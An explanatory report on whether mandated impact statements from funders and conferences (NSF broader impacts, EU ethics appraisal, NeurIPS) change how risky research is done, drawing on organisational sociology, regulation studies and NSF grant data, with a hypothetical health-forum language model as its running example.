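# Do funder-mandated impact statements change how risky research gets done?

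## What are mandated impact statements, and what would count as a change in research?

A mandated impact statement is a written account of how research may affect people outside the project, which researchers must supply to win a grant or publish a paper. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields of science and engineering, has judged proposals partly on their "broader impacts" since 1997. The European Commission has applicants work through a list of ethics issues that runs from human embryos to artificial intelligence (AI). In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the world's largest AI conferences, told authors to add a section on the societal consequences of their work, good and bad.

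Supporters of such requirements hope they will change the research itself. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) include such changes among the possible benefits of the NeurIPS rule. Researchers may look for ways to prevent a harm they have foreseen, or they may redirect their work. They may also write the section without changing their research.

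To see how these outcomes differ, suppose a university group wants to train a language model on several million posts scraped from public health forums, to learn how patients describe the side effects of drugs. The posts include user names, and many mention a diagnosis, an employer or a home town. The group plans to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. The model can reproduce passages of its training text, and nobody can recall the weights once they are public.

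### How a grant runs, and where a funder can ask

If the group applies to NSF, its university submits the proposal. According to NSF, a program officer (a scientist, engineer or educator on the agency's staff) first checks that the proposal is complete and follows the rules. The proposal then goes to merit review, where experts assess proposals to help the funder choose among them. For years NSF normally sought at least three outside reviewers. Under NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), two reviewers are enough, and one can be on NSF's staff.

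The reviewers only advise. The program officer weighs their opinions against the needs of the whole portfolio and recommends funding or declining the proposal, and a division director usually makes the final scientific decision. A separate office then reviews the business and policy side, and only a grants officer there can commit NSF's money.

Once the research begins, the funder sees much less of it. According to the *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide (PAPPG)* (2024), accountability for NSF's normal type of award rests mainly on technical progress and financial reporting. A group that promised a safeguard and quietly dropped it could probably file satisfactory reports, unless the funder had asked specifically about the safeguard. Some NSF grants run for a year at first, with later instalments that depend on results and available funds, which gives the agency another chance to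 ask. NSF's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) proposes to rename the guide and remove policies the agency no longer considers relevant.

A funder can demand a statement with the application, between the decision to fund and the release of the money, or during the project. Its leverage differs at each point. At application, it has many proposals and knows little about any of them. After selection, it has a short list and still holds the money. Canadian federal funders require ethics approval at this second point rather than at application, according to *Ethics and integrity*, a page from Canada's innovation ministry, ISED. A requirement of this kind is a funding condition. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes one that Stanford University has attached to AI grants. Once the funder has paid out the money,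 its main leverage is the threat of withholding the next instalment.

### Benefits, risks and things one can check

Funders mean different things by "impact". NSF wants a benefit statement, an account of the good a project will do. In *Broader Impacts*, NSF asks applicants, "How does your research benefit society?" Reviewers consider the potential benefit, the plan's originality and soundness, and the team's qualifications and resources. None of these five criteria mentions harm. The forum group could truthfully answer that its model will help doctors spot side effects, without mentioning the patients' names. Prunkl and colleagues observe that applicants can in principle raise negative effects under such criteria, but have little incentive to.

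In a risk statement, researchers describe the harm a project could do and how they will reduce it. Asking for one does not guarantee a useful answer. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which the EPSRC, a British research council, had nanoscience applicants submit a register of possible environmental, health and societal impacts and any ethical concerns. Very few applicants addressed environmental effects, and none addressed future effects on society. Most wrote about relatively minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, they said they had no guidance on how to assess impacts and felt unqualified to do it. The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

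Safety documentation adds plans, commitments and reports that somebody can check during the project. The closest equivalent in routine use is the EU's ethics appraisal. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) warns applicants that their answers will become part of the grant agreement, may create binding obligations, and may later be checked, reviewed or audited. For AI projects, the Commission asks, where relevant, for a detailed risk assessment and a mitigation plan that cover development, deployment and the period afterwards. The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) describes the process for the EU's main research programme. Independent experts help the Commission screen proposals, and serious or complex cases get a fuller assessment before the grant agreement is signed. The experts' requirements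 can enter the agreement as deliverables, which the project owes the funder just as it owes its scientific results. A proposal that still lacks clearance after a second assessment is not funded.

How much an impact statement commits a research group to depends a good deal on its wording. "We will follow best practice on privacy" is boilerplate that would fit many projects and commits the group to nothing. An auditor could check a more specific promise, such as "We will delete user names before training and report by month twelve how often the model reproduces real posts."

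### Why conferences come late and ethics boards look elsewhere

Conferences make similar demands, but near the end of a project. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, point out that by the time reviewers see a paper, its authors have usually chosen the problem, collected the data, built the system and run most of the experiments. A conference reviewer could still influence the release of the forum group's weights, but the scraping and training would already be finished.

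Prunkl and colleagues compare the main arrangements by the research they cover, the effects they consider and their timing. NeurIPS asked about both good and bad effects of nearly all research, but late in the process. Funders ask early and about all research, but mainly about good effects. Institutional review boards (IRBs), the US committees that protect people who take part in studies, act early and consider harm, but only direct harm from the research process in studies of human subjects. None of these bodies asked about wider harms across all research while the study design could still be changed.

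The limit on IRBs is deliberate. Under the Common Rule, the federal regulation that governs them, an IRB weighing a study's risks should leave out the "possible long-range effects" of applying the resulting knowledge, such as effects on public policy (Department of Health and Human Services, *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018). This makes some sense, since a board with a wider remit could block a study because its members disliked where the findings might lead. But the exclusion would also cover an insurer that downloaded the forum model to guess at customers' illnesses.

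The forum project might not get that far. Under the Common Rule, a study has human subjects if the researchers interact with living people or use identifiable private information about them. The group never contacts the people who wrote the posts. Information is private if people could reasonably expect that nobody was observing them or that what they disclosed would not be made public. Posts on an open forum often won't meet that test. Even if a board decided that patients on a support forum did expect privacy, the project could still be exempt under a clause covering secondary research on identifiable private information that is publicly available. Bernstein and colleagues report that many IRBs decline to review AI research that does not directly involve human subjects.

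*The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, by HHS's advisory committee on human research protections (SACHRP), recommends that IRBs identify and minimise risks to living people whom the research exposes to harm, whether or not they meet the definition of a subject. This might benefit a relative whose illness appears in somebody else's post. The recommendation is only advice, however, and the regulation's exclusion of long-range effects still stands.

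### Five levels of change

Nishi and colleagues compared rejected or withdrawn papers with later versions to decide whether authors had responded to an ethics flag, which a conference reviewer uses to record an ethical concern about a paper. They sorted the differences into no observable change, mainly rhetorical change, and changes to procedures, methods or both. These categories form a scale that also suits grants if we rename "rhetorical" to "framing" and add a level for the choice of project.

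| Level | What the researchers alter | The forum project |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Nothing that bears on the risk | The group writes a paragraph on privacy, trains on all the posts and publishes the weights |
| Framing change | The description: claims, limitations, discussion of harms | The paper warns that the model may repeat personal details; the data and the release stay as they were |
| Procedural change | Consent, access, release, oversight | The group shares the weights only with researchers who sign an agreement |
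| Method change | Data, models, evaluations, experimental design | The group removes names and places before training, and tests how often the model reproduces real posts |
| Change in the choice of project | The question, or the system to build | The group abandons the model and interviews volunteers about side effects |

A framing change can be useful, since a clear warning might stop a hospital from using the model carelessly. But it leaves the model as it was, and Nishi and colleagues do not count it as a change in the research. The levels above it overlap. For example, a group that seeks consent from forum members and then trains only on the posts of those who agree has changed both its procedures and its data.

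The scale measures how far a change reaches into the research, not how much harm it prevents. Keeping the weights off the internet is only a procedural change, but it may protect more patients than hastily deleting names. A promised change counts only if the group makes it. If the proposal mentions restricted access but the group publishes the weights anyway, that counts as no change.

### Why almost nobody measures harm

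Impact statements are meant to reduce harm, but studies of them hardly ever measure harm because it is hard to observe. If the forum model led to harm, it might do so years later, through a stranger's use of a product that combined the weights with other people's work. If a safeguard prevented a harm, there would be nothing to observe.

Effectiveness should be easier to measure in research on human subjects, because the people at risk are known and the harm often happens during the study, but the US has not measured it there either. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, counts about 2,300 institutional review boards (IRBs) in the country and notes that one HHS agency aims for just three or four routine inspections a year. It concludes, in a passage quoted in the University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem*, that the two responsible agencies had not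 assessed whether IRBs are effective, largely because they had not worked out how to. GAO recommended that they examine ways of doing so, and HHS agreed. Researchers who study AI statements therefore look at changes in the research instead, and assume that at least some of those changes make people safer.

### What would have happened anyway

Even a clear change in method does not prove that a mandate worked. Suppose 100 groups propose models like the forum project under a mandate, and 30 restrict access to their weights. If 25 of 100 similar groups would have done the same without having to write a statement, the mandate accounts for five. An evaluator without that comparison group might credit the mandate with all 30.

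The quality of impact statements doesn't help show whether requiring them changed the research. Careful groups tend to write thoughtful statements and also handle data well, so the two would be correlated even if the requirement had no effect. Nishi and colleagues face the same difficulty when comparing successive versions of a paper. The comparison shows what the authors changed but not why, because a project may develop for reasons unrelated to the reviewer.

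Dropped projects, by contrast, can hide a mandate's effect. If the prospect of explaining the risks persuades ten of the 100 groups not to apply, the funder receives 90 proposals, perhaps with no visible change in any of them, and its files don't show the mandate's largest effect. Nishi and colleagues concede that they may have missed authors who gave up a project after a flag, and so may have underestimated the influence of review. Abandoned proposals are also hard to interpret, because the group may have decided against the project or may have taken the same plan to a company that didn't ask about the risks.

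### Three ways a mandate could work

The most direct way an impact statement could help is by making its authors think about the risks. Someone in the forum group, for example, might realise while describing the risks that the posts contain names, and raise it at the next meeting. This can happen only if the design can still be changed and the writer knows enough to see the problem. Many of the nanoscience applicants evidently did not know enough.

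A statement can also help funders choose between proposals. If it leads reviewers to prefer a rival proposal that gets similar results from volunteers' data, the research that gets done changes even though neither group has changed its plan. An evaluator who looked only for changes within projects would miss this. The effect depends on reviewers who can tell a serious risk assessment from one that is only well written, and who let the assessment count against an otherwise strong proposal.

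A statement can also change research by creating commitments that the funder can check. The researchers' own views then matter less. A group that thinks the privacy worry is overblown may still delete the names if its next payment depends on it. This requires specific wording, someone with the time and expertise to check, and a consequence if the group falls short.

The three can conflict. A group that thinks honestly about its model will write that it might expose a patient, and if reviewers also use that statement to rank proposals, a rival that doesn't mention its risks will look safer. Stanford's procedure eases this conflict because the ethics panel reviews a project only after merit review has recommended it for funding. The researchers still want the money, but by then admitting a risk can't lower their ranking against competitors.

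## Why do some paperwork requirements change conduct while others produce boilerplate?

Governments and companies often make people write plans, assessments and policies, hoping to change what those people do. Since the 1970s, sociologists have developed an explanation of why this so often fails. Other researchers have measured cases where it seems to have worked, such as factories that had to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals. Little of this work concerns research grants, but a grant applicant, like a factory manager, can do what the document describes or merely write it.

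### Why organisations comply on paper

In the 1970s most theorists explained an organisation's formal structure (its departments, policies and procedures) as a way of coordinating work. But researchers kept finding rules that people broke and decisions that nobody carried out. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) proposed that organisations adopt much of their structure because society expects it. A safety department makes a company look responsible to courts, insurers and investors, which helps the company raise money and survive, whether or not the department prevents accidents. A no-smoking sign protects a building's owner from a charge of negligence even if everyone ignores it. Economic forecasts can reassure investors although "no one may read, understand, or believe them".

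Rules of this kind are general, so they may not fit a particular case. A curriculum prescribed by the government, for example, may not suit the children in a given classroom. Enforcing every such rule would disrupt the work, and inspecting closely would create a public record of how often staff ignored the rules. So managers keep the formal rules but leave staff to do their work. Sociologists call the resulting gap between policy and practice decoupling. According to Meyer and Rowan, outsiders such as accreditors, trustees and government agencies tend to take credentials and stated goals at face value, because this makes for a steadier relationship than constant inspection.

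Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where outputs are hard to judge, and they mention research and development units alongside schools and government offices. Their paper has no dataset, but it draws on examples and earlier studies and suggests how others might test the theory. They decline to say whether decoupling is bad overall, since people whose employers trust them may work harder. The theory explains how empty compliance can persist for years without complaint, but not how common it is.

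In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It did not clearly define discrimination, as the podcast Talking About Organizations explains in *Organizations and Law*, so employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant. Edelman argued that employers have the most freedom to do this when a law is ambiguous, regulates procedures more than results, and is weakly enforced. They then tend to comply symbolically, by creating visible signs of commitment, such as an equal-opportunity office or a written policy, that need not restrict what managers do.

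Edelman surveyed 346 organisations to trace when they set up such offices and rules. Her data can show how these symbols spread, but not whether they affected hiring. Still, her three conditions describe many impact statements well. A funder might ask for "a discussion of societal risks", have reviewers score the paragraph, and never look at it again. Her argument would also predict the boilerplate that some NeurIPS authors wrote.

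### Why checking may not help

A funder could respond by checking whether researchers keep their promises. Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, warned in *The Audit Society* (1997) that checking can become a formality too. From the 1980s, British governments demanded more and more proof that public bodies performed well. But auditors rarely have the time or expertise to judge a surgeon's operation or a teacher's lesson. They check instead whether the organisation has a procedure and whether its records show that staff followed it, so organisations learn to produce good records.

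Power thought auditing could go wrong in two ways. An organisation may set up a compliance unit to satisfy the auditors while everyone else works as before. Or staff may organise their work around the audit and neglect whatever the auditors don't count. He drew on examples from company accounts, universities and medicine but did not measure whether audited organisations performed worse than others, so his book is useful as a warning but does not estimate the harm.

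*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) reviews the research on decoupling and argues that sociologists have paid too much attention to the gap between policy and practice, and too little to a more common gap between means and ends. People may do exactly what a policy requires without achieving its goal. Suppose the group in the forum project promises to delete user names before training its model. If it never deletes them, there is a gap between policy and practice, and a competent auditor would notice. If it deletes every name, the auditor would find that it had kept its promise, but the model might still repeat a post about a rare illness in a small town, and a neighbour may recognise the patient.

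More inspection could fix the first problem but worsen the second. Bromley and Powell argue that when it is unclear how an activity relates to its goal, monitoring it makes organisations more complicated, keeps them constantly reforming, and often diverts resources from their main purpose. A laboratory might spend its privacy budget on documenting that it deleted names rather than on finding out whether deleting them protects anyone.

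People don't always decouple, or let their practice diverge from their stated policy, on purpose. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that companies under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination from the centre, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes emerged without anyone intending it. A research group might likewise break its promise because the postdoc who wrote it has left and nobody else has read it. Reminding such a group of its promise would probably help more than threatening it with penalties.

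### Environmental impact statements

The best-known requirement to write about consequences is in the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. Before a federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as building a dam, it must write a detailed statement of the likely effects and the alternatives. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, liken the planning that governments now require of private companies to this requirement. The Act doesn't oblige the agency to choose the least harmful alternative. An agency can describe in full the damage a dam will do and then build it, so one might expect the statements to have no effect on what agencies decide.

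Serge Taylor, a political scientist, argued in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) that environmental impact statements were often more than boilerplate. He studied the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service, which were run largely by engineers and foresters. To write the statements, the agencies needed biologists and other environmental specialists, who were newcomers there. These specialists cared about environmental effects and could raise problems with their colleagues while a design could still change.

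On their own, the agency's specialists might have had little influence. But environmental groups and other agencies could read the drafts and object. If a statement skipped a serious effect or an obvious alternative, opponents could sue, and a judge could hold up the project until the agency did the analysis properly. A biologist could therefore warn a project manager that a thin analysis might delay the project by a year. The outside critics relied on the specialists' published work to see what was worth challenging. In Taylor's account, the insiders and the outsiders made each other more effective.

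This argument explains persuasively how a statement could change a project, but offers weaker evidence of how often that happened. Taylor studied two agencies in depth. Congress had imposed the requirement on all federal agencies at once, so there was no similar group without it for comparison, and the environmental movement was growing at the same time. The mechanism also depends on the courts. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on these statements, which presumably makes the biologist's warning less frightening.

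Grant applicants mostly avoid this kind of scrutiny because funders generally keep proposals confidential. A patients' group, for example, could not read the forum project's risk statement, let alone sue over it.

### Rules that require a plan

A regulator can tell a factory what equipment to install, limit how much pollution it releases, or make it study its own risks and write a plan. According to *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), equipment rules suit factories that resemble one another, and pollution limits work if the regulator can measure pollution cheaply. The case for requiring plans is strongest when factories differ a lot and the harm is hard to measure, because companies know their own operations best. Research projects fit these conditions about as well as any industry does.

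Whether a plan changes anything depends on the company's incentives. Some companies would act on a study's findings but never do the study because they don't expect it to pay for itself. Requiring these companies to plan is enough to change what they do. Coglianese and Lazer think that, more often, acting on the plan would also cost the company money, so the regulator has to enforce both the planning and the follow-through.

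Enforcing only the follow-through can backfire, as one of their examples shows. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that a study will uncover a saving of $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to it on average, so it will do the study if it costs less than that. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the study will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, which the regulator will force the company to carry out for $2 million. The expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the company prefers not to do the study. A funder that held researchers to every safeguard they mentioned, without also requiring a serious search for risks, would give them a similar reason not to search.

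Massachusetts's Toxics Use Reduction Act requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to analyse where the chemicals go, write a plan for using less, and have a state-authorised planner certify it. They don't have to carry out the plan, and the public can't see it. Yet Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That is encouraging, although the companies were describing their own behaviour and might have done some of these projects anyway.

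*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) provides a better test. It follows just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time, comparing those in the fourteen states that adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s with those in other states. Plants under the planning laws cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report that the cut was nearly 60,000 pounds larger than at comparable facilities. Of the studies here, Bennear's gives the best reason to think that making people write a plan can change what they do.

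The figure may be too high, though, because plants report their own releases, and only for chemicals above certain thresholds. A plant that drops just below a threshold can stop reporting, and the data then look as if it had stopped polluting. Stavins and Miller (2004), in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on the grant that supported this research, estimate that such effects could account for up to 40% of the decline recorded in Massachusetts. Bennear's comparison should remove some of this error, since plants in every state face similar federal thresholds, but a planning law may give plants an extra reason to get below them. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* adds that closer monitoring can push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports.

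Food safety shows how planning rules can fall short. In the 1990s US regulators began requiring meat and fish processors to identify the points where contamination could occur, set limits for each, and keep records. According to Coglianese and Lazer, the Food and Drug Administration could inspect fish processors only once a year, and usually examined one product line. About half the time the line wasn't running, so the inspector just reviewed the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors still lacked a compliant plan.

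The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant, but they had judged carcasses by sight and smell for decades and generally lacked the expertise to evaluate a plan for controlling microbes. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need up to five more years just to review the plans they already had.

Coglianese and Lazer also point out that a company has little reason to write down a hazard that inspectors would never find on their own, especially if it is expensive to fix. Yet regulators require companies to write the plans because companies know about hazards that inspectors don't. Risk statements have the same problem. A reviewer can guess that forum posts contain names, but only the research group knows that its model repeated a patient's post word for word in an early test, and the group may prefer to leave that out.

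### Giving somebody the job

Edelman left open whether equal-opportunity offices helped the people they were meant to serve. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, examined 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002. They matched yearly federal reports on each workforce with a survey of when the employer had adopted each of seven diversity measures. They compared each workplace with itself over time, controlling for national trends and changes in things such as size, lawsuits and the local labour market.

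The table shows how the odds that a manager belonged to each group changed after an employer adopted a measure. The odds are the share of managers in the group divided by the share outside it. A dash means Kalev and colleagues found no statistically significant change.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
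| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training for managers | – | −7% | – |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | – | −8% |
| Networking programmes | +8% | – | −9% |
| Mentoring programmes | – | +24% | – |

The measures in the top three rows make somebody responsible for progress. Training and ratings aim to correct managers' biases, and they did little good on their own. Training, ratings, networking and mentoring all tended to work better at workplaces where somebody was responsible for diversity. Kalev and colleagues interpret assigning responsibility as a remedy for decoupling, in which managers with production targets to meet neglect a goal that everyone shares but that is nobody's main job.

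Some of these percentages describe small absolute changes. At the average workplace that set up a committee, black women went from 1.4% of managers to about 1.8%. Comparing a workplace with itself rules out the possibility that some employers had always cared more, but not the possibility that an employer started to care more. A new chief executive might have set up the committee and also promoted more women, in which case the chief executive's decisions, rather than the committee, would explain the increase.

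The affirmative action plan is the closest of the seven to an impact statement. From 1971 the US government required its contractors to write one every year, with goals and a timetable, and to put a staff member with real authority in charge. (President Trump revoked the order behind these plans in January 2025.) Kalev and colleagues cite an earlier study of 3,091 contractors by the economist Jonathan Leonard, who found the goals so optimistic that virtually no employer met them. Employers that set higher goals still saw more change. So a plan can change behaviour even if nobody fulfils it, and an auditor who checked only whether employers had met their goals would have judged the plans worthless.

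### What separates the cases

One difference is what the people writing a plan stand to gain. A factory that uses fewer chemicals often saves money, so some Massachusetts companies needed only a push to look for ways to use less. Researchers seldom save anything by protecting strangers' privacy, so a requirement only to write a plan would probably change the forum project less than it changed the factories.

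It also matters whether a knowledgeable reader can object. Critics of environmental statements included scientists with a strong interest in finding mistakes. The meat inspectors were in the plant every day but often couldn't tell a good plan from a bad one. Inside their organisations, the environmental specialists and diversity staff had the time and a professional reason to pursue the matter. A named person in the forum group who had to track its promises might do something similar, at least if the lead scientist listened.

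Consequences seem to matter even in schemes presented as cooperative. Coglianese and Nash describe a study by Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson of the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) effort to clean up the Charles River in Boston. The agency had set a shared goal for water quality, but Ray and Segerson argue that the accompanying inspections and enforcement produced much of the cleanup. In a separate, voluntary EPA programme, more than 300 metal-finishing firms showed lower environmental impacts than in 1992, but Jason Scott Johnston found that many of the improvements came before the programme began in 1998.

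Specific wording makes a plan easier to enforce, up to a point. Massachusetts asks for a "good faith and reasonable effort", which gives an inspector little to enforce. The EPA's rule on chemical accidents lists eight subjects that a company's operating instructions must cover, from start-up to equipment inspections. If the list gets too long, however, the company loses the freedom to deal with its own risks, which was the reason for requiring a plan. Coglianese and Lazer note that some regulators keep the binding rule general and put the detail in optional guidance. A funder could do the same, although applicants may well treat the guidance as a list of phrases to copy.

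These conditions are inferences from a few cases that differ in many other ways. None of these studies varied the conditions one at a time, so it is hard to say which matters most.

### A small model of the author's choice

A simple calculation shows how some of these conditions interact. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and a stripped-down relative of Coglianese and Lazer's model. Suppose a researcher can write a thin statement and carry on as before, or make a real change that costs *c* extra hours of work. Let *d* be the chance that somebody catches the thin statement, and *L* the loss to the researcher if that happens. A researcher who cares only about time makes the change if

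*d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a researcher caught submitting boilerplate loses 500 hours to a delayed grant and a rewritten proposal, while making the real change takes 40 hours. If *d*, the chance of being caught, is 5%, the expected loss is 25 hours and the researcher writes boilerplate. If *d* is 15%, the expected loss is 75 hours and the researcher makes the change. The tipping point is 8%, so in this example a funder would need to catch only slightly more than 8% of thin statements to change conduct.

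But this holds only for changes that require little sacrifice. If keeping the model's weights private would lose the group citations and collaborations worth 300 hours of work, the funder would need to catch 60% of thin statements. Abandoning the project would be an even greater loss. We should therefore expect even a well-run requirement to produce many small safeguards and few changes in what people study.

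The funder can also reduce *c*. If it supplied good software for removing personal details, and this cut the time needed for the change from 40 hours to 20, a 5% chance of getting caught would be enough.

Reviewers can remove the incentive to be candid by penalising candour. Suppose they catch 15% of thin statements but also object to 10% of candid ones. A candid author then has an expected loss of 50 hours, compared with 75 for a thin statement. Candour saves only 25 hours, less than the 40 it takes, so authors are again better off writing boilerplate. The incentive depends on how well reviewers distinguish careful work from careless work, not on how often they object.

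The chance of getting caught can also change during a project. Authors may drop a concession after a conference rejects their paper, since the next reviewers may not know they made it.

The model leaves out conscience, habit, learning and professional norms, which may matter more than the penalties. Some researchers would spend the 40 hours even if nobody checked. Robert Kagan's study of paper mills, which Coglianese and Nash summarise, found managers ranging from "true believers", who went well beyond the law, to laggards who resisted even their basic legal duties. Out of habit, a group will probably reuse what it has already written, whether that is a script for removing names or a stock paragraph on privacy. While writing the statement, researchers may discover that a safeguard is easier than they thought or improves their data. They also care what their colleagues regard as normal practice,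 which no funder sets by itself.

Penalties can also affect these motives. Meyer and Rowan argue that inspection lowers morale because it violates the assumption that everyone is acting competently and in good faith. If they are right, more checking by a funder may lead researchers who would have written boilerplate to adopt more safeguards, but it may also reduce the goodwill of those who would have been careful anyway.

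## What has the broader impacts criterion changed?

Since 1997, NSF grant applicants have had to argue that their project would benefit society as well as science. Researchers have studied the effects of this requirement using public abstracts, confidential grant files and surveys of several thousand scientists and officials. They have mostly counted the teaching, outreach and similar activities that applicants added to their projects, and few have checked whether the research itself changed.

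### How NSF arrived at two criteria

NSF judged proposals by one criterion in 1951, five in 1967 and eleven in 1974, according to a timeline in *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026) by the National Science Board, which sets NSF's policies. From 1981, NSF used four: the researcher's competence, the intrinsic merit of the research, its usefulness, and its effect on the infrastructure of science. So reviewers were supposed to consider usefulness well before 1997.

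In 1993 Congress required federal agencies to evaluate their programmes and account for the results. Watts, George and Levey (2015), in *Achieving Broader Impacts in the National Science Foundation, Division of Environmental Biology*, describe NSF's two criteria of 1997 as a response to this requirement. "Intellectual merit" meant a project's potential to advance knowledge. For "broader impacts", NSF suggested that reviewers consider how well a project would promote teaching and training, involve under-represented groups such as women and ethnic minorities, improve research facilities and networks, spread its results widely, and benefit society.

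The National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body that advises governments, reviewed the new criteria in 2001. It thought it was too soon to judge their effect and urged NSF to make their aims clearer. From 2002, NSF required applicants to address each criterion separately in their one-page summary and returned proposals that didn't. But in a 2007 letter, *Broader Impacts Review Criterion*, NSF admitted that many researchers had "a less than clear understanding" of what "broader impacts" meant.

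For a later, larger review, reported in *National Science Foundation's Merit Review Criteria*, the National Science Board (2011) invited more than 8,800 applicants, reviewers, staff and others to give their opinions, and 4,516 did. Respondents generally understood intellectual merit, but many treated the 1997 questions on broader impacts as a checklist that every proposal had to cover in full.

The Board kept both criteria, as Congress had by then required, and rewrote the guidance. Under the new guidance, which NSF applied from 2013, reviewers were to ask the same questions about the broader impacts plan as about the science. Applicants had to give the plan its own section, and grant holders had to report on it.

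The Board expected researchers to carry out and document the activities they had promised, but not to show individually that the activities had worked, because an evaluator can learn little from one small outreach project. It preferred to assess effects across many projects or a whole university. This is reasonable, but it means NSF can know that a summer workshop took place without knowing whether the students learned anything.

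### How a benefit statement can pull against safety

Because NSF asks about benefits, the forum group could satisfy the criterion without thinking about the patients' privacy. It could promise to hire two undergraduates, run a workshop at a local high school and give a talk at a science museum. These activities might all be worthwhile, but they wouldn't stop the model from repeating people's names.

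Some broader impacts could increase a project's risk. NSF's 2002 examples, which Watts and colleagues reproduce, include open-access databases and research software. A group that publicly released its model's weights could reasonably claim credit for sharing its results, even though releasing them is the riskiest step in the project. Since December 2025, NSF has also required grant holders to share all the data behind a publication as soon as it appears, unless they justify an exception in their data plan. The forum group would have a good case for an exception, but it would need to realize that it should request one.

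The criterion might reduce risk by accident. If the group offered to present its plans to a patients' association as outreach, someone in the audience might object to the use of their posts. But that would depend on the group choosing this activity and holding the meeting before training the model. In 2022 Congress told NSF to have applicants consider foreseeable risks as well, but for most of its history the criterion did not direct them to do so. The evidence below is therefore about whether a funder can change conduct by asking for benefits, and it bears on risk statements only by analogy.

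### What applicants promised

Most outsiders can't read the proposals, so they have studied the short abstracts that NSF publishes for each award. In *Opportunities for impact* (2013), Julia Kamenetzky analysed 360 abstracts from biology, engineering, and the mathematical and physical sciences, and found that researchers in different fields tended to offer different kinds of benefit. In *How broad are our broader impacts?* (2013), Nalini Nadkarni and Amy Stasch coded the abstracts of 296 ecosystem research awards.

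Watts and colleagues used confidential files to compare the abstracts with the full proposals for 280 of Nadkarni and Stasch's 296 awards. Only 66.4% of the abstracts mentioned at least one broader impact activity, but 96.4% of the proposals did, so judging by the abstracts alone would greatly overstate how many of these researchers had ignored the requirement. Just 1.1% of abstracts covered all five kinds of activity, compared with 23.6% of proposals.

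Nadkarni and Stasch's counts were too low, but their ranking of the activities researchers preferred probably holds, because each kind of activity made up a similar share of the total in the abstracts and the proposals. Activities for under-represented groups were the rarest in both, at 11% of the total in the abstracts and 12.3% in the proposals.

Almost everybody complied on paper and described something fairly specific. Watts and colleagues did not count ordinary journal articles as dissemination, for example, and counted undergraduate teaching only if the proposal explained how the students would be trained. But they also observe that most of the activities, particularly teaching, were already part of academic life. A professor who had always taken on two students each summer could now list them as a broader impact. We can't tell how much of this activity was new without knowing what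 the same professors would have done if NSF had not asked.

### What panels discussed and what researchers reported

To see what happened to the promises, Watts and colleagues examined 316 proposals submitted to NSF's environmental biology division between 2000 and 2010, half of which NSF had funded. For each proposal, they recorded which of the five kinds of activity the applicant had proposed and which appeared in the review panel's summary. For the 158 funded projects, they also read the latest progress report or the final report.

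The panel summaries mentioned fewer kinds of activity than the applicants had proposed, for both funded and unfunded projects. Watts and colleagues think broader impacts may have had little influence on what panels recommended. A panel could have considered an activity without recording it, but a summary is meant to explain the recommendation, so the omissions are some evidence for their view.

Funded proposals contained slightly more kinds of activity than declined ones, with 534 in total against 485, or about 3.4 per proposal against 3.1. Watts and colleagues see this as favourable to the review process. But it is weak evidence that broader impacts won anyone a grant, because the study did not adjust for the quality of the science, and an applicant who prepares the experiments carefully may well prepare the outreach carefully too. However, funded proposals included 16.7% fewer direct benefits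 to society, such as helping a government agency to use the results, than declined ones. Watts and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have found this category vague or unimportant.

The table compares what the 158 funded researchers proposed with what they reported. Each number is a count of projects, summed across the kinds of activity. The bottom row is the total minus the count for under-represented groups.

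| Kind of activity | Proposed | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| All five kinds | 534 | 506 |
| Involving under-represented groups | 82 | 39 |
| The other four kinds | 452 | 467 |

For four of the five kinds of activity combined, researchers reported slightly more than they had promised. Some had added activities during the project, particularly to share results and build infrastructure. This would be surprising if the promises were only boilerplate, because NSF did little during most of this period to make researchers report such activities.

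Projects were much less likely to report following through on promises about under-represented groups. About half of the funded projects promised an activity involving these groups, and a quarter reported one. Of the 82 projects that had promised such an activity, 47 reported none.

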